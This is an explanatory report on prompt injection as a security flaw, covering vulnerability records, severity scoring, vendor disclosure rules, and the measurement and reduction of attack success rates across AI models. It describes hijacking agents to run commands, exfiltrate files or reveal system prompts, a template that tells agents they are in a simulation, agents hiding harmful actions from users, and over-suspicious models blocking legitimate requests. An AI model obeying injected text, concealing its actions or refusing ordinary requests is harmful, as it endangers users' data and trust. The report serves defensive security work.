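The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists prompt injection as CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The entry defines it as building prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish user input from the developer's directives, and classifies it as a kind of command injection.

The CWE-1427 entry recommends cleaning user input so that it contains no misleading or dangerous characters. This can remove special markup, but not a request for confidential data written in ordinary language. The entry's advice to run each test case several times, and to test again whenever the model or its weights change, is sounder. The entry also warns that indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause and so need a different CWE number, but analysts often use CWE-1427 for it anyway.

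The Common Weakness Enumeration entry had 19 CVE records attached in mid-October 2026 and 32 by early December. That is still very few compared with the more than 10,000 records of all kinds that VulnCheck, a security firm that assigns identifiers, had published in the previous 180 days.

Of ten recent records under CWE-1427, two look misfiled. One describes an IBM operating system that can run a user's code with administrator privileges, and the other an installer from Johnson Controls that an attacker can make load the wrong file. The remaining eight are genuine AI cases:

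| Product | What an attacker could do | Fix listed |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe-Trading | Run commands with full privileges through text in a document or web page | Version 0.1.7 |
| LangAlpha | Run code and steal stored secrets through text on a web page | None |
| Strands environment tool | Turn off the masking of passwords and keys with a crafted prompt | Version 0.8.6 |
| Vikunja veans | Put instructions in a project title, which the software copied into the agent's own instructions | Version 2.7.1 |
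| DeepSeek-Reasonix | Inject instructions through a function that finds documents | Version 2.53.0 |
| Lavish | Read local files and send text to the agent through a server that didn't authenticate requests | Version 0.1.43 |
| Kiro Web | Run commands in a customer's hosted workspace through text that the agent repeated | Fixed by Amazon |
| REMS | Make a chat assistant reveal its hidden instructions | None |

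All eight records name an application or tool as the vulnerable product, never a model. In several, the missing control is one already seen at the triage stage. For instance, Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha passed the model's commands on without an approval step or a list of permitted commands.

The Kiro record is unusual because the flaw could be exploited when the tool ran with specific models, five of which the record lists as examples. Customers who knew only the tool's version could not tell whether they were exposed. The threshold for assigning an identifier also varies. In the REMS record, VulnCheck gave one to the extraction of a system prompt, which Microsoft does not consider a vulnerability. VulnCheck assigned four of the eight identifiers, so the list reflects which organisations look for these flaws more than how common the flaws are.

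### Scoring the invoice attack with CVSS

CVSS turns judgements about an attack into a score from 0 to 10. Suppose the team scores the invoice attack with version 3.1. The attacker works over the network and needs no account. The team counts only the theft of the spreadsheet, so the loss of confidentiality is high and there is no loss of integrity or availability. It also treats the harm as confined to one security authority, as the assigners did in the records above. The team still has to judge two inputs, attack complexity and user interaction.

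Under CVSS 3.1, attack complexity is low if the attacker can expect repeatable success and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. If the invoice works 10% of the time, an attacker who emails it to 1,000 employees can expect about 100 successes, even though any single email will probably fail. The definition is unclear about whether "repeatable" applies to a single email or to the whole campaign.

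User interaction depends on how people use the assistant. If it reads new mail automatically, the attack needs nobody's help. If it reads mail only when the employee asks for a summary, someone has to take part. Many assistants could do both. The four combinations give these scores:

| | Assistant reads mail automatically | Employee must ask for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Low complexity** | 7.5 (high) | 6.5 (medium) |
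| **High complexity** | 5.9 (medium) | 5.3 (medium) |

The same invoice can therefore be scored as a high or a medium finding. If the organisation sets repair deadlines by severity, the team could have days or months to fix it, depending on the score.

CVSS 4.0 handles chance somewhat better. It has a separate input, attack requirements, which an analyst sets to "present" if, for example, the attacker may need to launch the attack several times against one target. This fits the invoice well. But the input has only two values, so an attack that works half the time can get the same score as one that works once in a thousand attempts.

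Published scores differ on how complex an attack is when it relies on text the attacker has written. Amazon scored two flaws in Strands that both require a crafted prompt. Under CVSS 3.1, it rated attack complexity high for the consent bypass in the Python tool and low for the bypass of secret masking, but under CVSS 4.0 it set attack requirements to "present" for both. The consent bypass scored 8.1 under 3.1 and 9.2, or critical, under 4.0. VulnCheck rated complexity low for Vibe-Trading and high for Vikunja, although in both cases an agent reads text that an attacker has planted. A low complexity rating would have raised Vikunja's score from 3.7 to 4.6, moving it from low to medium severity. The assigners may have had good reasons for these choices, but readers can't work them out from the scores.

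The team can avoid much of this by scoring the bug rather than the attack. The approval step is missing on every run. If the team assumes that the model has already been fooled, attack complexity is low and the score stays the same when someone rewrites the invoice. The team can then report the measured success rate beside the score, along with the model and the number of attempts. This method does not work for the CV screener, which has no such bug to score.

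### What AIVSS, SSVC and EPSS add

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds factors that CVSS lacks. In the version that Starlog summarises, they include the model's robustness to attack, its exposure to techniques such as prompt injection, and the importance of the decisions it makes. A wrong medical classification therefore scores higher than a bad film recommendation. Counting the importance of decisions also helps when scoring the CV screener, because a rejected applicant is harmed even if no data leaks. The robustness factor lets the score reflect how likely an attack is to succeed, but an assessor still has to decide which attacks to try, how often to try them, and how much effort to assume the attacker makes. Unless all assessors make those choices in the same way, the added factors give them more to disagree about.

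Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a score. An analyst answers questions such as whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. The answers determine the level of urgency. One advantage for prompt injection is that the analyst doesn't have to express the attack's chance of success as a number.

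The US cybersecurity agency CISA had answered those three questions for all ten records. It reported no active exploitation and marked only the Johnson Controls installer flaw as automatable. Rating the Vibe-Trading flaw as not automatable is defensible, because the attacker has to wait for an agent to open the right page. A flaw in a mail assistant that reads its inbox automatically should probably be rated automatable, since a short script can email all 1,000 employees. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* notes that the organisations assigning CVEs don't commonly supply SSVC data, so the team would have to answer the questions itself. If the result was urgent, the team would still have no guidance on what to do when no patch exists.

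The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published CVE within the next 30 days. It is useful for deciding which of hundreds of patches to install first, but it adds little here. It covers only flaws with a CVE, which leaves out the company's own assistant and many hosted services. It also forecasts whether attackers will try, whereas the team needs to know how often they would succeed. The forecast draws on exploitation that defenders have already detected, so it may underrate attacks written in ordinary prose, which are harder to recognise than a known string of malicious code.

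Exploitation data is clearly valuable. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security firm Tenable said that a CVE record identifies a vulnerability but does not show whether an organisation should address it first. He wanted information on active attacks and on whether an attacker can reach the flaw in a particular environment. The mail assistant's team is a better source on the second point than any public score, because it knows who can write to the inbox and what the assistant can open.

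### What vendors agree to receive

A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's product first needs a way to report it. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists for nine AI-related categories. They searched bug bounty platforms, the web and the vendors' own sites for reporting channels.

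They found no channel at 96 vendors, or 36%. Only 48, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws explicitly. Within the AI-specific policies, the share that accepted a report depended heavily on the kind of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Share in scope |
|---|---|
| Violations of general security goals, such as unauthorised data access | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
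| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false output) | 17% |

The 71% for prompt injection covers at most the 48 vendors that mention AI, so no more than about 34 of the 264 vendors, or 13%, explicitly accept such reports. Another 115 accept security reports without mentioning AI, and some of them may accept a prompt injection report. The study also covers only what companies wrote, which may differ from how they treat reports. Still, the top row of the table suggests that a report titled "assistant sends internal files to outside addresses without approval" is more likely to be in scope than one titled "prompt injection", even if both describe the same invoice.

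The large developers' own rules draw similar lines:

- **OpenAI** excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its CVE policy and directs reporters to other channels. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* covers text from third parties that hijacks its browser or ChatGPT agents, subject to the 50% threshold for success.
- **Microsoft** has a separate severity classification for AI systems, and Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. In December 2024, its Copilot bounty required a severity of "critical" or "important". Microsoft also wanted clear steps that reproduced the flaw on the latest, fully patched version.
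- **Google** defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme, according to Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*. It sends reports of content violations elsewhere.
- **Anthropic** takes vulnerability reports through the bounty platform HackerOne. Longpre and colleagues found that it allows anonymous reports, which only three of the 12 reporting systems they compared did.

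Reproducibility requirements favour reports about code. The invoice attack, which works 10% of the time, would fail OpenAI's threshold, and an engineer at another company might try it five times, see nothing and close the report. A good report therefore starts with the steps that directly trigger the software flaw, the missing approval step, because it can be reproduced every time. It then gives the prompt, the number of attempts and the number of successes.

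### What an embargo can achieve without a final fix

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed period, normally once a fix exists. This period is called an embargo. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so an embargo that lasts until one exists could be permanent. OpenAI asks reporters to keep a flaw confidential until "a solution or sufficient mitigation is in place", and the CVE Program likewise describes an embargo as time for the supplier to develop a fix or a mitigation.

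The word "sufficient" leaves the vendor a lot of discretion. The finder and the vendor can narrow it by agreeing on a testable condition, such as "the assistant cannot email an outside address without approval". They also need a date when the embargo ends even if the condition hasn't been met. Otherwise, a vendor that never adds the approval step could keep the finding quiet indefinitely.

An embargo of this kind can still protect people. Microsoft closed EchoLeak's routes before the public learned about them. When customers run the software themselves, the vendor can use the embargo to prepare instructions as well as a patch. Amazon told users of the Strands environment tool to upgrade and to replace any credentials the agent's host had held, because an attacker might already have copied them. But an embargo does not stop another attacker from finding a different wording in the meantime.

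Defenders who rely on CVE records may hear about a flaw long after it becomes public. A flaw in Vibe-Trading was public on 29 July 2026, and its CVE record appeared 84 days later. For a flaw in Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents, the gap was 166 days. Teams that use such tools should also follow each tool's own security advisories.

### Whether to report single prompts

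Bargury argues for publishing working prompts and keeping private reports for flaws in an agent's architecture. A vendor may have made a risky design choice without realising it, and a private report gives it time to correct the design. But a vendor that blocks a reported prompt and calls it fixed misleads customers about the danger. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he adds that building any agent means trading safety for power, and that organisations can't judge the trade without vivid examples of what goes wrong.

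His comparison with malware is weaker here than it looks. As he acknowledges, defenders often publicly share a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a malicious file without containing it. A prompt has no useful equivalent, because changing one word changes the fingerprint. Defenders therefore need the text itself, which is also all an attacker needs.

Finders have other reasons to report a single prompt privately first. A vendor can use it to retrain a model or test the next one, as OpenAI did with the attack that made its browser agent send a resignation letter. The prompt may also reveal an unguarded route out of the system that the finder didn't notice. Some attacks work on several companies' models, and Longpre and colleagues point out that recipients don't share reports with one another by default, so publishing after telling only one vendor exposes the others' customers without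 warning.

Attackers can soon reword a blocked prompt, so a long embargo is not justified. A short delay with a fixed end date gives vendors most of the benefit of a private report. After that, the finder can publish the method, the affected design and the measured success rate, but withhold the exact text if a serious exit is still open. A flaw in the architecture justifies a longer delay, because the vendor can remove it.

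### One report for several recipients

The invoice finding concerns at least three organisations: the model's developer, the assistant's vendor and the employer. The finder currently has to locate and fill in a different form for each organisation that accepts reports. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, whose forms ranged in length from seven fields, for OpenAI's bounty programme, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the forms collected only the model's name, or left the other details to a free-text box.

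Longpre and colleagues propose FLARE-AI to replace the repeated form-filling. The open-source system accepts security vulnerabilities, safety hazards and incidents that have already caused harm. The finder first classifies the problem, and the answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory. The system then produces a standard report that software can read, which the finder can download and send independently or route to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. Longpre and colleagues developed it after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted detail, and the conditional questions are meant to satisfy both.

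A shared report would help most with attacks that work across models, since every affected developer could learn of them at the same time. It would also give more people a working attack before anyone had a defence, so the finder would need to choose recipients carefully and give them all the same publication date. The report should also state who must act. For the invoice, the finder should ask the assistant's vendor specifically for the approval step, because if the report gave only a general warning about prompt injection, each of the three organisations could assume that another would deal with it.

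## Measuring how much risk remains

Once the vendor adds the approval step, a tester can confirm that it works and close the bug. The entry for the model itself stays open and needs an estimate of how often an attack on the mail assistant would still succeed. Testers estimate this by attacking the assistant many times and counting the successes. This attack success rate is either the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt does. For the same model, the share of attempts can be under 1% while the share of scenarios is over 30%.

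### The choices behind a success rate

To measure prompt injection, a tester has to decide which scenarios to use, who attacks, how many attempts they get and what counts as success, whereas checking a patch takes one input and one expected result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition whose results show how much these decisions matter. The security firm Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and with government AI institutes from Britain and the United States. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

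Each of the 41 scenarios combined a harmless task, a place where the attacker could insert text, and a harmful action the attacker tried to provoke. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the body of a marketing email. The attack works if the assistant marks a message about an important deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. Attackers succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that call tools, 3.1% against agents that operate a screen and mouse, and 2.5% against coding agents.

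In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the answer. This definition makes the published rates much lower than the rates of harmful action. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its answer met the concealment criteria in only about half of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest published rate, 0.5%. Only 24% of its harmful actions passed the concealment check, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The mail assistant's team should count every forwarded spreadsheet as a successful attack, because the data has leaked whether or not the employee notices. It should record concealment separately, because nobody has a reason to respond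 to a theft that stays hidden.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The success rate was 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Even Opus 4.5 looks much weaker when the results are counted by scenario, since participants attacked it successfully at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or 35%.

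Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates were about five times those in the competition because the rerun excluded the weak attempts. Success also depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked on. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 model succeeded on Opus 4.5. A tester who collects attacks from a weak model and tries them on a strong one will therefore underestimate how vulnerable the strong model is. The attacker's skill matters too. OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red and found that the company's earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red's prompt injections.

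A more capable model isn't necessarily safer, so a team still has to measure its remaining risk. Across the 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between scores on a hard science test and resistance to injection, and it could easily have arisen by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, but attackers succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often.

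### Results for the main developers

Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Attacks from these rounds supply the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which several developers now use to compare their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the benchmark's first-quarter version. That version has 28 scenarios covering coding, tools and computer use, in which the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm such as data theft or an unauthorised payment. After removing duplicates, Anthropic selected 1,130 attacks that had worked on many models.

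The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts. All the models used extended thinking, writing out their reasoning before acting.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
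| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic published these figures and its own models performed best, which is a reason for some caution. But it tested its own models without added safeguards and tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include some, so any difference this made would have favoured the competitors. Anthropic also warns that its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because participants had attacked that model directly in the round that supplied the attacks.

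OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has since reported that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra, a newer model, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used 1,810 attacks, including some from the April round. Sol's rate in Anthropic's test was 20.0%, so results from the two tests shouldn't be combined in one ranking. Astra was clearly more resistant than Sol. It was probably still less resistant than Opus 5, but settling that would require testing both models on the same attacks with equivalent safeguards.

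Both companies have since released more models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several later additions to the GPT-6 family. A team should look for results for the exact version its assistant runs on, because neighbouring versions can differ a lot. For example, Luna's rate was more than twice Sol's, though both are GPT-5.6 models.

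### Repeated attempts

Attackers rarely stop after one email, so the team needs to know how risk grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The attacker comes away with nothing only by failing *k* times in a row, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*k*. On the benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, so the formula predicts about 3.0% within 15 attempts. Anthropic reports 2.0%. Rounding accounts for some of the difference but not all of it, since even a rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. For weaker models, the gap is larger:

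| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The formula fails because *p* is an average over scenarios that differ widely in difficulty. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time in one scenario and never works in nine others. The average is 2%, so the formula predicts a 26% chance of success within 15 attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly succeed in the weak scenario and will always fail in the rest, so the true average is just under 10%. The formula overestimates the average whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, because extra attempts add little where success is already likely and nothing where it is impossible.

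In Anthropic's coding test, attacks succeeded far more often in some scenarios than in others. An automated attacker called Shade, made by Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Without added safeguards, 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000. If every attempt had had the same chance, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but it did so in only 13. Its success rate against Opus 4.8 was much higher, at 7.03%. At that rate, equal chances would have produced a success in practically every scenario, but Opus 4.8 withstood all 200 attempts in 17 of them.

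In the computer-use test, all of the successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios. The overall success rate was 0.54%, but in that scenario it was about 7.5%, which would give an attacker with ten attempts a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The average would greatly understate the risk to an organisation that used the agent in a similar way. A team should ask its vendor for results by scenario, including where attacks succeeded and why.

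Clustering also changes the likely outcome of a mass mailing. Suppose an attacker sends one malicious invoice to all 1,000 employees, and the average success rate for such emails is 0.2%. The expected number of thefts is two, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they were independent, there would be an 86% chance of at least one theft. Suppose instead that one invoice in a hundred works 20% of the time and the rest never work. The average is still 0.2%, but in 99 campaigns out of 100 the attacker would get nothing, and in the other he would steal files from about 200 employees. The company would see long quiet periods and could learn little from them about the size of the eventual loss.

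The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it assumes attackers learn nothing from their failures. In the public competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against several models came faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because someone had found an approach that worked and others reused it. In the most successful template, the attacker told the agent it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. With small changes of wording, this template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant submitted all 63 successful versions.

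Published margins of error can mislead for the same reason. Dziemian and colleagues give the 4.8% rate for tool-using agents a 95% confidence interval of 4.7% to 5.0%. This interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with the data, is narrow because there were so many attempts. But a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes, and the tool-using agents appeared in only 18 scenarios. Different participants or scenarios could easily produce a rate well outside that range.

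Counting scenarios instead gives wider, more realistic margins. Opus 5 failed in 13 of the 40 scenarios in the coding test, which is consistent with a true failure rate of about 20% to 48%. Anthropic reports seven failures for Sonnet 5 and eight for Mythos 5 on the same test, but these differences are too small to establish which of the three models is the most robust. Opus 4.8 without extended thinking failed in 38 of the 40, and the margin of error cannot explain the gap between that result and Opus 5's.

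### What a zero can establish

Sometimes no attack in a test succeeds. In July, Anthropic reported that nobody had hijacked Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios when it ran with auto mode, the company's strongest set of added safeguards. The Decoder reported that the model "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection.

Vulnerable scenarios may still exist even if a limited sample contains none. If their true share is *q*, the chance of finding none in 129 is (1 − *q*)^129, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 2.3%. The result therefore rules out a share above 2.3% at 95% confidence, but a share of 1% or 2% remains quite possible. Dividing three by the number of scenarios tested is a common way to approximate this upper limit.

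The number of scenarios is a better basis for this limit than the number of attempts, because attempts within a scenario are far from independent. The attacker made ten attempts in each scenario, or 1,290 in total, and counting them all separately would lower the limit to about 0.23%. But ten attempts at one web page mostly show whether that page is a weak point, and provide little evidence about the next page. Without auto mode, about 48 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in 11 scenarios.

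Ten attempts may also be too few to find a weakness. If an attack works on 5% of attempts, all ten will fail about 60% of the time, and the tester will record the scenario as secure. With 200 attempts per scenario, as in the coding test, the tester would almost certainly find the same weakness. The 2.3% limit therefore applies to scenarios that this attacker could break within ten attempts, and a more persistent attacker might break others.

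The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet. Anthropic chose them by hand and kept only those in which the agent was certain to see the attack. These choices make the test harder for the agent in one respect but leave it unrepresentative. The result doesn't directly measure the risk for an assistant that reads invoices, because none of the 129 scenarios involved a particular company's mailboxes, files and working habits.

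The Decoder's headline also gives the model too much credit. Without the added safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 15 when it did not use extended thinking. That is a real improvement over Opus 4.8, which failed in 81 scenarios without them. But Mythos 5, which failed in 71 scenarios without safeguards, also had no failures with auto mode, and Opus 4.8 had one, which is statistically indistinguishable from none. The evidence shows that one company's browser products resisted every attack in a demanding internal test. Calling the problem solved would require the same result against independent attackers who had studied the safeguards and had time to work around them.

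A test in which no attacks succeed may be a poor guide to later tests. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. In the July coding test, attackers succeeded against its successor, Opus 4.8, in 7% of attempts with extended thinking and 17% without. The tests may well have differed, so this doesn't show that the newer model was weaker. Still, a security team that had concluded from the February result that coding agents were safe would have been wrong about the model it was using by the summer. In the same February report, the success rate against agents that operate a screen was much higher, at 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts.

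OpenAI tested whether Astra would cheat at hacking exercises by attacking the test's own infrastructure, and it never did. OpenAI cautions that this does not show the model would respect every boundary in real use, because the test covered only two planted targets in unusual conditions. The same reasoning applies to prompt injection tests that record no successful attacks, because a real attacker can choose the conditions.

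### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed test uses the same list of attacks every time. It is easy to repeat, allows fair comparisons between models and quickly shows whether an update has made an assistant worse. But it measures resistance only to the attacks on the list. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence, as a competent criminal would. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that fixed tests overstate how well defences work, because adaptive attackers got past defences that had reportedly stopped every attack in earlier tests.

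Fixed tests also become less informative over time. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI dropped two of its own tests for the same reason. A perfect score on an old test may mean that the model is robust, or only that developers have trained it to resist well-known attacks.

The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark is itself a fixed list, although a fairly new and difficult one. Its first-quarter attacks predate Opus 5, so nobody wrote them to exploit that model's particular weaknesses. The origin of the 1,130 attacks matters a great deal because, in the first competition, attacks on strong models transferred well and attacks on weak ones transferred badly. Anthropic chose attacks that worked on many models, which should make the test harder, but an attacker working directly on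 Opus 5 might have found better ones.

Some tests described as adaptive are only partly so. In Anthropic's computer-use test, Shade worked directly on the test cases, but in the coding test it attacked the new models with attacks it had developed against earlier ones. An attacker who had practised on Opus 5 might therefore exceed the 0.56% success rate measured in the coding test.

OpenAI's results suggest that training and testing a model with the same attacker can overstate its improvement. GPT-Red generates the attacks in OpenAI's internal test and also supplies material for training the models to resist them. On that test, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an eighteenfold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, an improvement of about threefold. The number of attempts differs, so the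 two improvements are not directly comparable, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. A similar split would make its prompt injection figures more convincing.

The models also rank differently in the internal and external tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the internal rates for indirect attacks as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna the most robust. Gray Swan's benchmark reverses the order, with Luna the weakest by a wide margin.

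Having people attack a live system is a stronger test. Anthropic had reported on such bug bounties for earlier models, and in July it was still setting one up for Opus 5. Gray Swan has organised a three-week public bounty against complete commercial agents, including the software around the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far. Its results should be more useful to security teams than those of earlier contests, because they also have to defend complete products.

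### Advantages that real attackers may lack

Test attackers also have advantages that would make published rates higher than those in ordinary use. In the public competition, participants could read the conversation before writing their attack, and they knew the exact tool call they had to provoke. A real attacker would usually have to discover these details first. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn of conversation, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. Anthropic makes a similar point about its adaptive tests, noting that a real attacker doesn't know how a particular organisation has set up its agent, and that every failed attempt increases the chance that someone will notice.

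This objection is fair, and how strong it is depends on the target. Someone attacking the mail assistant may not know what the salary spreadsheet is called or whether the employee can open it. But if the assistant is a commercial product, the attacker can practise on a private copy first. The attacker may not even need inside knowledge, because an instruction to forward "any file about salaries" leaves the search to the assistant.

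Calling the measured rate an "upper bound" is also too strong. The competition allowed the attacker one message in one place, whereas a real attacker could write again after seeing a reply, or plant text in several documents. An attack also counted as a failure if the agent's answer revealed it, although the harm might already have occurred. These rules lower the measured rate, while the attackers' inside knowledge raises it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

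A success rate also doesn't measure how many attacks arrive. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. If the mail assistant receives 50,000 outside messages a day and one in every 100,000 contains a competent attack, the company would face about 180 attacks a year. At a success rate of 0.2%, it could expect one theft roughly every three years, but at 3.1% it could expect between five and six a year. The one-in-100,000 rate is a guess, and changing it to one in a million would reduce the expected thefts to a tenth. Changes in the success rate are therefore easier to interpret than any forecast of incidents based on it.

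### A test for the mail assistant

The team can use published results to choose a model, but it still has to test its own assistant, with its own tools and permissions. It should start with what an outsider could send, such as invoices, CVs, meeting invitations, delivery notices and replies to existing conversations, and pair these with harmful goals, such as forwarding a file, deleting a message or leaving a warning out of a summary. The scenarios need to differ in substance, because 300 rewordings of the same invoice would mostly test the same weakness.

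The number of scenarios determines how small a failure share the team can rule out. If no attack succeeds, about 300 scenarios are enough to rule out a share above 1% at 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%. The number of attempts per scenario determines how small a weakness the team can find. Thirty attempts are usually enough to reveal an attack that works 10% of the time, but finding one that works 1% of the time as reliably takes about 300. Running 300 attempts in each of 300 scenarios means 90,000 runs, which may cost too much. A sensible compromise is to make 30 attempts in every scenario and many more where an attack seems to partly succeed, for example when the assistant drafts the forwarded message but doesn't send it.

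The team should define a successful attack as an event that software can detect. For example, it can put a dummy spreadsheet with a unique marker in the test mailbox and count an attack as successful when the marker reaches an outside address. It should run the test with and without the approval step. If the team tests only the complete system, that system might block every theft, and the team wouldn't know how often the attacks fooled the model or how much the result depended on employees refusing the request.

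At least some attempts should come from a person or program that can see the assistant's responses and revise the attack. The team can keep the successful attacks as a fixed list for testing later versions, but passing those tests doesn't prove that a version is safe. The entry in the risk record should be specific enough for someone else to repeat the test. It might read: "Version 4.2, approval step off, 300 scenarios, 30 attempts each by an attacker who could see the responses; files left the company in 12 scenarios and in 0.3% of attempts." With only the 0.3% figure, a manager could not tell whether the assistant had rare, scattered failures or a dozen weak points that an attacker could use repeatedly.

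## Lowering the chance that an attack succeeds

Once the mail assistant's team has measured how often attacks succeed, it can try to lower the rate. The assistant's software can mark the malicious invoice as outside content, a detector can scan it for hidden instructions, training can make the model less likely to follow them, and a classifier can check the resulting email before the assistant sends it. All four defences are probabilistic, so some attacks will still succeed. They can also interfere with legitimate mail, slow the assistant down or make it less useful.

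### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the company that built the application has the most authority, the user comes next, and the text of an email or web page comes last. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 for browser use on simulated web pages that contained injected instructions, and rewarded it for recognising them and refusing to comply, even if they sounded official or urgent. In Anthropic's test, an automated attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 13.8% against Sonnet 4.5, although the two models also differ in other ways.

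Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) reports an improvement of 10% to 63% from instruction-hierarchy training, depending on the benchmark. Even on the best benchmark, models behaved correctly only about 95% of the time. Newer models seem to do much better, but Red Hat's other objection still applies. The model's developer fixes the ranking during training, but the people who build an application are the ones who know how far to trust each source. The mail assistant's team might want to treat a message from the finance director differently from a stranger's invoice, and a general-purpose model has no built-in rule for that.

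Training can also make a model too suspicious. Legitimate emails often contain requests, such as "please send the revised quote to my colleague", and an assistant that treats them all as attacks is useless. Resistance therefore doesn't always improve from one model to the next. In a coding test, attacks succeeded on 7.03% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.34% against its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic says in its May 2026 system card that Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless content for an injection less often, and calls this the better trade-off.

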